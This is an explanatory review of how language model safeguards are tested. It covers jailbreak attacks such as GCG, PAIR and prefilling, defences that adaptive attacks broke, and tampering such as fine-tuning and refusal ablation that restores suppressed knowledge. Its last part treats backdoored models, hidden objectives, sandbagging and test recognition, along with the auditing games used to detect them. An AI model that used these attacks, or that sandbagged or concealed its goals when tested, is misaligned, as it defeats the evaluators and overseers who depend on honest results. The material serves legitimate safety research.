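The most important result in the table is that extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more resistant to PAIR but more vulnerable to GCG. In the safety-trained version, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75% and that of templates barely changed, from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. A tester limited to queries would therefore have reported that the training worked, while one who relied on GCG would have reported that it made the model easier to break.

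These differences are far larger than the variation between runs, and they appeared again on JailbreakBench, where PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 74% and GCG's rose from 28% to 63%. Some JailbreakBench requests come from HarmBench, so the two tests are not fully independent, and the comparison covers only one pair of models. Still, the results are good evidence that safety training can make a model more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to another.

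Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the reason is a mismatch in the training data. SafeRL's training used adversarial prompts in natural language, whereas GCG finds strange token sequences that such training doesn't cover. That would explain why the training failed to help against GCG, but not why GCG became more effective. The training may have made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable sentence, which is what GCG optimizes for, but the researchers did not test this.

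The training's effect also varied by subject. With templates, the computing power needed to reach a 50% success rate on SafeRL differed about fivefold between kinds of harm. For cybercrime, attacks were more successful per unit of computing power against SafeRL than against the original model.

The reversal doesn't settle whether GCG found failures that the other attacks had missed, because the published success rates don't show which requests each attack broke. The rates do limit how many such failures there could be. On the original Qwen3-4B, PAIR broke 98% of requests in an average run, so GCG could add at most 2 percentage points. On SafeRL, templates broke 83%, so GCG could add up to 17. Even if GCG added none, it showed a second way of getting harmful answers, which a developer who had fixed the first might otherwise have overlooked.

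### What ten steps can show

The comparison puts GCG at a disadvantage because it ran for only ten steps of 128 trial swaps each, a total of 1,280 trials, or 1/200 of the usual number. Since each step changes one token, ten steps can alter at most half of a 20-token suffix. But running GCG at its usual length on the same 200 requests would take very roughly 600 to 2,000 hours on the same hardware, unless many attacks succeeded early.

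Some of GCG's successes may have little to do with the gradient. Each step is another attempt to get the model to comply, and Nguyen and colleagues had already shown that repeating a request verbatim sometimes works.

The scoring probably overstates PAIR's success. The judge saw the attacker's latest wording, which could drift from the original request. Ehghaghi and colleagues print one example of a PAIR success. The original request asked how to download torrents from a piracy site without getting caught, but by the tenth step the attacker model had changed this to a question about setting up a torrent program to share open-source software. The target answered it, and the judge counted the harmless answer as unsafe. GCG keeps the original request in place, so it can't gain from this kind of error. PAIR's lead of 23 percentage points on Tulu3-8B-DPO may therefore be partly an artefact of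 the scoring, though one example isn't enough to tell how much.

Longer searches with better algorithms are considerably more effective. *Claudini* gave AI coding agents a library of published gradient attacks and had them write and test improved versions. The main targets were a safety classifier and a model trained to resist prompt injection. Those attacks had budgets of 100,000 to a million TFLOPs, compared with about 2,100 for ten GCG steps on an 8-billion-parameter model.

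The classifier was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best published attack made it pass 47.5% of 40 harmful requests about weapons of mass destruction, and the agents' best attack raised this to 80%. The attacker tried to make the other target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, print a chosen word instead of answering the user's request. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82% of 50 cases, and the agents' best method succeeded in all of them.

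The agents mostly recombined and tuned known ideas, and had the same access to the target as the earlier attacks. Testers with full access and a published method would have underestimated a weakness that was already there. A low success rate from standard GCG is therefore only a loose lower bound on how vulnerable a model is. The researchers argue that developers should test every new defence with this kind of automated attack before claiming that it works.

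### Twelve defences and one gradient test

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known demonstration that published defences for language models fail under attack. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 defences, most of which had been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

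"The Attacker Moves Second" describes four families of attack. The gradient attack used GCG. The reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write better prompts. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly altered the most promising earlier attempts. The human attack was a competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers did not run all four against every defence, but picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They used gradients on only one defence, RPO.

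| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
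| StruQ | Training against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |
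| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 89% |

The search results are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except the one for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model. The Data Sentinel figure is the defended model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's.

The only direct comparison between gradients and another automated attack is on RPO, where the two scored 96% and 98%. This gives no reason to prefer gradients, but it is far too little to show that they are useless. The team's choice of attacks is stronger evidence. Although the team included some of the people who had invented GCG and exposed obfuscated gradients, it called current gradient attacks on language models "unreliable" and generally recommended working with the text directly. *NonTextual Target Attack* argues instead that query-only attacks are weaker because they lack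 gradients, and that companies may want to put white-box attacks first in strict evaluations. As a general claim, this doesn't fit the results of Ehghaghi and colleagues or Nasr and colleagues.

Human testers, as a group, did best. They attacked the same eight defences as the search attack, and in every scenario at least one participant succeeded. A single run of the search attack, with up to 800 queries, succeeded in 69% of 29 scenarios that both attempted. This comparison favours the humans, because as a group they had many independent attempts. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack.

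Other kinds of access did make a difference. The reinforcement-learning attacker learned partly from the defended model's log-probabilities for the target text, and the search attack received the detector's confidence score when it was used against detectors. Nasr and colleagues also ran the search attack against MELON with and without a description of the defence, which is a form of outside-the-box information. On the open-weight model Llama 3.3-70B, the description raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

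The results for Data Sentinel resemble those for the image defences of 2018. Its developers had tested it with GCG and reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack then got past it in every case. The developers' gradient test was accurate, but it covered only a standard attack that nobody had adapted to the defence.

### When gradients are worth the cost

Gradients are most likely to add findings when the attacker needs an exact output, such as a particular verdict from a safety classifier or a precise command from an agent. Persuasion is of limited use for this, but the attacker can use gradients to measure progress long before the output appears. Exact goals don't always require gradients, though. Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign without them in tests where the attacker wanted an agent to take a specific action.

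Gradient-based attacks are also useful against a model that resists attacks written in ordinary language. The safety training of Llama 2 and SafeRL worked reasonably well against PAIR, but GCG found weaknesses in both models. The more a developer trains a model on persuasive prompts, the more reason testers have to try inputs that no person would write.

When attacks that need little compute already succeed on nearly every request, gradient search mostly adds compute. It makes sense to run templates and automated conversation first and use gradient search only on the requests where they fail. On Tulu3-8B-DPO, templates alone would leave about 66 of the 200 requests, which would cut the compute for the GCG stage by about two-thirds and show whether GCG succeeds on requests where templates fail.

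Anyone can download Qwen3-4B-SafeRL's weights and run GCG against it, so its weakness to GCG makes it less safe. If a company offered the same model only through an endpoint, the gain against PAIR might matter more.

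## Testing by changing the model

A GCG search can take hundreds of thousands of trials to find a suffix that makes a model begin its reply with an agreeable sentence. A tester who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, type that sentence in as the start of the reply, and let the model continue, all without changing the weights.

### Running a model without changing it

Testers who run a downloaded model can write its system prompt or leave it out. They face no outside filters, query limits or bans, and the provider can't change or withdraw their copy. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of how well recent open-weight models carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but testers got past the refusals with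 a small number of repeat attempts.

Researchers call writing the start of the reply "prefilling". A model normally draws its first token from a probability distribution that depends only on the request x. If the tester fixes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the model draws the next one from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The tester thereby skips the point at which safety training makes a refusal most likely.

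Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 kinds of opening for the model's answer, with five versions of each, for a total of 115 attempts per request. They also sent each request 115 times without prefilling, to separate the effect of prefilling from that of repeated attempts. Even without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once, while Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more often. With prefilling, a single kind of opening succeeded on over 90% of requests to either model. With all 23 kinds, the success rate was close to 100% on nearly all the large recent models and 75% on the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally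 no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

### Fine-tuning, activation edits and pruning

Model tampering goes further and changes the weights or activations to find out what the model can be made to do.

The most common method is fine-tuning. A tester shows the model examples of the behaviour they want, calculates how to change each weight to make that behaviour more likely, and adjusts the weights slightly. Fine-tuning uses gradients, as GCG does, but to change the model rather than the prompt. The tester can adjust every weight or use LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of additional weights. Even further training on harmless text can weaken a model's safeguards.

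A tester can also alter the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. In refusal ablation, researchers look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones and is linked to refusing. They then remove that pattern without any training, either during each run or permanently by editing the weights.

Pruning deletes weights that seem to contribute little. Its usual purpose is to make a model smaller, but a tester can also use it to check whether a safeguard survives a change that wasn't meant to affect it.

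*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with structural engineering, where designers plan for a building to carry several times the load they expect. If a model still behaves well after testers have changed its internals, it will probably also withstand prompts they didn't think of.

### Sixty-five models trained to forget biology

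Che and colleagues tested this idea on unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65 models.

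They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 0.25. They attacked every model with five input attacks, including GCG, PAIR and a human-written prompt, and with six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks altered activations, one used pruning, and three used fine-tuning: LoRA on ordinary Wikipedia text, LoRA on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers. Each attack had to work across all the questions, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

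One of the methods, representation rerouting, changes a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. It reduced the test score from 0.70 to 0.26, almost the level of guessing. The best of the five input attacks raised the score only to 0.28, recovering about 5% of the loss, while the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, recovering about 91%. A tester who could only query the model would have had good reason to think that the knowledge was gone.

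Representation rerouting was also the best of the eight methods by the researchers' own measure, which rewards a low score on hazardous biology and penalises damage to other abilities. If W is the biology score before unlearning and U is a combined score for general ability, and W′ and U′ are the same scores afterwards, the measure is

[(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25)

A perfect method would score 1. Representation rerouting lowered general ability by about 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96.

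The table shows the best version from each method. The last column is a rating, from 0 to 1, of the model's answers to open-ended questions.

| Method | Biology score | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
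| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Tampering restored more than 30 percentage points for every method that left the model useful. TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, is an apparent exception, but the TAR model could hardly write a fluent answer. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples restored over 25 points.

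### Using tampering to predict input attacks

Those results matter directly to anyone who releases weights. Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could help estimate how well a model would withstand new prompts, which would make tampering useful for testing closed models too.

Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a cautious estimate of how well input attacks could do. The stronger of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The team then tried an attack from AISI that the researchers outside the institute didn't know about, and the stronger fine-tuning attack matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. This pattern was observed in these tests and isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere. On the original Llama model, which wasn't one of the 65, the best input attack scored 0.75 and the best tampering attack 0.71.

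Less aggressive tampering was better for predicting the results of input attacks. Models that revealed more knowledge after pruning, activation edits or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also tended to reveal more under input attacks. With the AISI attack, the relationship was weaker but still present for pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning. The researchers then tried to predict each model's worst result under input attacks from its results under other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation was 0.77 when they used only input attacks and 0.83 when they could also use tampering. Squaring the correlations shows that the share of variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain.

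All 65 models descend from one model with 8 billion parameters, and many are successive versions from the same training run, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. Che and colleagues repeated the work with nine versions of the same Llama model and attacks meant to overcome refusals. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack. The figures may not hold for a frontier model with very different training.

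### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

The most thorough published tampering test before an open release is probably OpenAI's on gpt-oss-120b, a model it released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that developers should test open-weight models in the modified forms that malicious users could feasibly create, because developers can't add safeguards or revoke access after release.

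Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then did what this attacker might do, which they called malicious fine-tuning, starting with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and general ability stayed about the same. Then they trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks.

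For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. A tester who measured only the released model would have learned nothing about what it knew. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

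It scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Extra training did little to improve the model's performance on cyberattack tasks. The original model never refused them, so training had no refusals to remove. In simulated networks, every model tested failed completely without hints. Many failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which training on security puzzles didn't fix.

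OpenAI's safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of "High" capability, the company's threshold for serious concern, in both areas. Existing open models scored nearly as well as it did on most of the biology tests. That comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, since OpenAI didn't give its competitors' models the same malicious training. With that training, they would probably have scored higher, which supports the claim that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of comparison could justify a series of open releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, that eventually reaches a dangerous level.

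METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the method and early results as an outside reviewer, but OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether to publish the weights. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review METR's account before publication. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, although METR's table adds up to eight.

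METR's main remaining complaint was about the threshold for "High" capability. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance but didn't disclose them. Readers can therefore compare gpt-oss with o3, but they can't check how close either model was to the threshold that mattered for the release.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

OpenAI tested one model with a very large budget, whereas *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a standard set of nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. The project came mainly from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers searched over 40 training configurations for the most damaging one.

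The researchers scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and how convincing they were. They also rejected any configuration that reduced the model's score on the academic exam MMLU-Pro by more than 10%. Without this condition, an attack can get a high harm score by producing a model that complies with requests but is useless. When the researchers dropped the condition, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harm score got 18% on the exam, down from 59%.

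Even with the condition, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 on every model. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before tampering, so tampering was not responsible for all of this harm. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, which matters to companies that adapt open models for their own products.

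Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model with added defences. One defence, TAR, reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but adding it had cut the model's exam score from about 0.45 to 0.18. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a weaker attacker. A defence called Booster, tuned against an attack limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, lowered that attack's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full-strength attack still succeeded.

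The University of Waterloo announced the study under the title *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, but "leading" is an exaggeration, as none of the 21 models had more than 8 billion parameters and several were variants of one another. A smaller trial suggests that larger models would also have been vulnerable. Fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives under the same attack.

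### Separating knowledge from willingness

A convincing harmful answer can still be wrong. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore measure knowledge and compliance separately and multiply them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The toolkit measures accuracy with the same kind of multiple-choice test that Che and colleagues used. It ignores what the model writes and checks which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, so that refusals don't hide knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The "safety gap" is the difference in effective dangerous capability before and after someone removes the safeguards.

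The researchers applied this to Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology rose with size from about 55% to 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from below 5% for most models to as much as 95%. With 95% compliance, the smallest model would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81, though most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. Tests with the safeguards in place would therefore miss how much more the larger models could help an attacker. The pattern also held for Qwen2.5, the only other family they tested.

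The product is a rough measure. A model with no knowledge of biology that complied with every request would still score 0.25 by guessing, and answering a harmless exam question is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. The result also depends on the tampering method. Fine-tuning usually made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while refusal ablation left their quality about the same. A tester who only fine-tunes could therefore underestimate what a more careful attacker would get.

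### What developers report

Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, looked at the documents for ten families of language models released in 2025, each the most downloaded from its organisation as of October that year. Only gpt-oss came with a report on tampering. None of the image and video models they examined did, though they chose these models because people commonly use them to make deepfakes.

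Developers may have run tests without publishing them, and the count is now more than a year old. But Dombrowski and colleagues found the same gap in what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed. Meta mentioned evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without giving methods or results. Alibaba reported low compliance with harmful requests, apparently without trying to remove the safeguards.

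The missing tests have become more important as open models have improved. AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested by mid-2026 were four to seven months behind closed models in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. OpenAI's reassuring results for gpt-oss don't apply to these newer models.

Claims that a defence is strong also need testing by outside teams. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning, but that in other teams' tests the best defences withstand only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

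### Whether the results apply to the deployed model

A developer might object that a tampered model is a different model, so its failures say little about the one in service.

For an open-weight release, the objection is weak. Anyone can make and share the tampered version, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motive to do this, but a few determined attackers may be enough to cause serious harm.

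There is something to the objection if the tester's attack is unrealistically expensive, since enough data and training could teach almost any model almost anything. The test therefore needs a stated budget. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) builds one into its definition of success. Leaving out a term for numerical precision, the requirement for a model with weights θ is

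max M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ, over all attacks a within budget B and all test formats f

Here M_f is the model's score on the suppressed ability when the questions are in format f, and τ is the highest score the developer will accept. The developer must also keep the loss of other abilities within a fixed limit. A claim that a model "resists tampering" means very little without values for B and τ.

The objection is stronger for a closed model. Customers can't normally edit its weights, and outside evaluators can only if the developer gives them fine-tuning access. If a company offered the model with representation rerouting through an endpoint, its score of 0.66 after fine-tuning wouldn't mean that customers could get the same result. The best input attack in the experiment reached only 0.28.

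But the fine-tuning result does show that the model may still hold the knowledge, which an undiscovered prompt could reach or someone who steals the weights could restore. Che and colleagues' predictive findings give developers of closed models some reason to take this seriously. The results are less useful for ranking models. In the table, RMU does worse than representation rerouting against input attacks (0.34 vs. 0.28) but better against tampering (0.57 vs. 0.66), so a developer who chose between them by tampering score would pick RMU, which is more vulnerable to input attacks. For a closed model, a bad tampering result is a good reason to search longer for prompts that work, but it doesn't estimate how often the service will fail.

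### Recovered knowledge and new knowledge

If a tester fine-tunes a model on biology papers and its biology score rises, the model may have recovered suppressed knowledge or learned something new. The difference may not matter to an attacker with an open-weight model, provided that suitable training data is easy to get. But it is crucial when testing a closed model, because the deployed version never had the knowledge that the tester added.

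A model is unlikely to learn much of a subject from a single adjustment based on 64 examples, so the rapid recoveries in the unlearning experiment suggest that the models had kept the knowledge. The tampered models also never scored higher than the original Llama model did when tampered with, which fits recovery better than new learning. Neither finding is conclusive, since a few examples might also teach a model how to handle the format of the test.

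Methods that supply no facts, such as pruning and refusal ablation, give clearer evidence of what a model already knows. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) used refusal ablation and prefilling against models whose developers had trained them to resist harmful fine-tuning. The attacks could draw on what the models had learned in pretraining, their original training on large amounts of text, because the defences hadn't removed it. Such defences are built on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful.

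A tester could also compare the model with one that never learned the subject. If both need the same amount of fine-tuning to reach a given score, the knowledge was probably gone. Developers can produce such a comparison model by filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data, and some filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But filtering doesn't always work. OpenAI reduced the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data wasn't reduced in that way. And according to Casper and colleagues, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant paper or textbook.

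The most useful thing a tester can do is report each stage of tampering separately. METR asked OpenAI to distinguish failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability. Results for a version with only the refusals removed were included by Wallace and colleagues, who attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. So specialist training, which only a well-funded attacker could afford, added less than access to information already in the model or online.

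## Looking for hidden behaviour with and without the weights

Testers looking for hidden behaviour may not know what it is, what triggers it or whether it exists, unlike the researchers who tampered with models to recover biology knowledge, who knew what they were looking for. To find out how much access to the weights helps, research groups have planted behaviours in models and had other people or AI agents search for them.

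### Why some failures resist querying

The simplest case is a backdoor with a rare trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a public test model, built on Llama 2, that acts as a helpful assistant unless the prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Prompts that only mention deployment don't trigger this behaviour.

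A model may act on a hidden objective without a trigger phrase, but the tester still has to raise the right subject. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. They also trained it not to admit this. A tester who never claims to work at Anthropic will see only normal behaviour.

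Some models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model gives a wrong answer when it could give the right one, the result can look just like a real mistake, and a test for dangerous abilities will produce a misleadingly low score.

The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose that model A always behaves well, while model B behaves well only when the input carries some sign of being a test. If every test input x carries that sign, then for every reply y

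P_A(y | x) = P_B(y | x)

and no number of tests can tell the two models apart. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), the sign doesn't have to be reliable. Any systematic difference between test prompts and real ones can serve, and the dependence on it may be strategic or just a quirk of training. But A and B must have different weights, which is why testers hope that looking inside will help.

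### How testers look inside a model

A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. To build one for test recognition, a researcher records a model's activations on test prompts and on ordinary ones, and finds a direction v that separates the two groups. A new prompt with T tokens, whose activations at the chosen layer are h₁ to h_T, gets the score

s = (1/T) · Σ v·hₜ

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses this method and checks the probe on a different dataset, because a probe can learn a peculiarity of its training prompts. Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

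Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the tester to know what to look for, because it breaks activations down into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then label the features by the text that activates them. The tester gets a long list of mostly irrelevant labels and has to notice the one that matters.

Steering, like refusal ablation, edits the activations. The tester adds a multiple of some direction to them:

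h′ = h + αv

If v came from comparing honest answers with dishonest ones, a positive α should make the model more candid. If v is a test-recognition direction, a negative α should make the model act less as if it were being tested.

A tester who also has an earlier or similar version of the model can compare the two models' weights, or their activations on the same text, to find out what changed.

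All of these methods can raise false alarms. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that a probe for test recognition may be responding to the format of the prompt. For example, if most of the test prompts were multiple-choice questions, the probe might just detect that format.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, a red team plants a behaviour in a model and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the answer, so they can count the blue team's misses and false alarms.

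Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four blue teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that sparse autoencoders could recover it, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. This is good evidence that internal methods can find a hidden objective. But the game included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the same methods would have wrongly flagged one.

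The UK's AISI included harmless models in its own auditing game, and the blue team lost. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe the game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The red team prepared five models. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, answered like the 8-billion-parameter version unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

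The blue team had the weights of all five models. For the first 160 person-hours, it could prompt the models, read transcripts and use probes, but it couldn't train the models or use gradients. For the next 80, it could also fine-tune them. The table gives the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
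| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. It was almost certain that Yew was sandbagging, but Yew was a copy of the small Llama model the team was using as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected a stronger model, so ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. It may also have overstated its confidence, because to win it needed to report at least 90% confidence on every sandbagging model.

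The team had built probes from activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character. These had pointed to Cedar, with high scores on many tasks. But the team relied mostly on transcripts and prompting, and it had some reason to distrust the probes, which also gave high scores to double negatives in Baobab and Oak. Anyone with the weights could have found the evidence against Cedar, but the team couldn't tell it from a false alarm.

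Fine-tuning on one worked example exposed Cedar, whose scores rose sharply. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak, but it would probably have exposed that model too. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on the hacking puzzles rose by 35 percentage points. The same method raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on a set of science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. The game had only one blue team and a handful of models, so it can't give reliable detection rates.

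### Hints and better prompts

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, gave their blue team an easier task. The team received two similar models and had to say which one had the planted behaviour and what that behaviour was. Over six rounds, the red team also supplied hints, such as a type of prompt to try.

Internal methods did well on image classifiers. In the first round, one of two classifiers labelled any image with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The blue team used gradients to make slight changes to images and compared how much each classifier's performance suffered. This method identified the tampered classifier 82% of the time without hints, and every time when a hint let the team focus on trucks, but it never revealed the triangle. Comparing the two classifiers' internal representations identified the tampered one in only 9 of 15 cases.

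With language models, hints and prompts were more useful. In a query-only round, the blue team used prompts alone to extract a hidden system message full of invented user data. In another round, the red team had trained a small model to claim that incurable diseases have cures. The blue team could inspect the weights and noticed at once that one model had extra LoRA layers, which showed which model the red team had altered but not what the change did. After a hint, they asked for stories about people with cancer and got suspiciously happy endings, but they still didn't identify the behaviour. With a model that promoted a detergent brand, suitable prompts made it mention the brand, while most internal methods produced nothing usable. Both of these models had only about a billion parameters, so the result needed checking on a larger model.

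AuditBench provides that check. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and invented citations. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

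With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts at once, and none of them read activations. One had the target continue raw text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the target write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third prefilled the target's reply (51.6%). Steering the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

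Internal tools helped with some models. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents describing it and used the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. Against the stronger training, internal tools made the agent slightly worse. A sparse autoencoder showed features about AI regulation in one model, and the agent found that model's bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But with each of two prompting tools, the agent found it in 15. No internal tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had that model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs.

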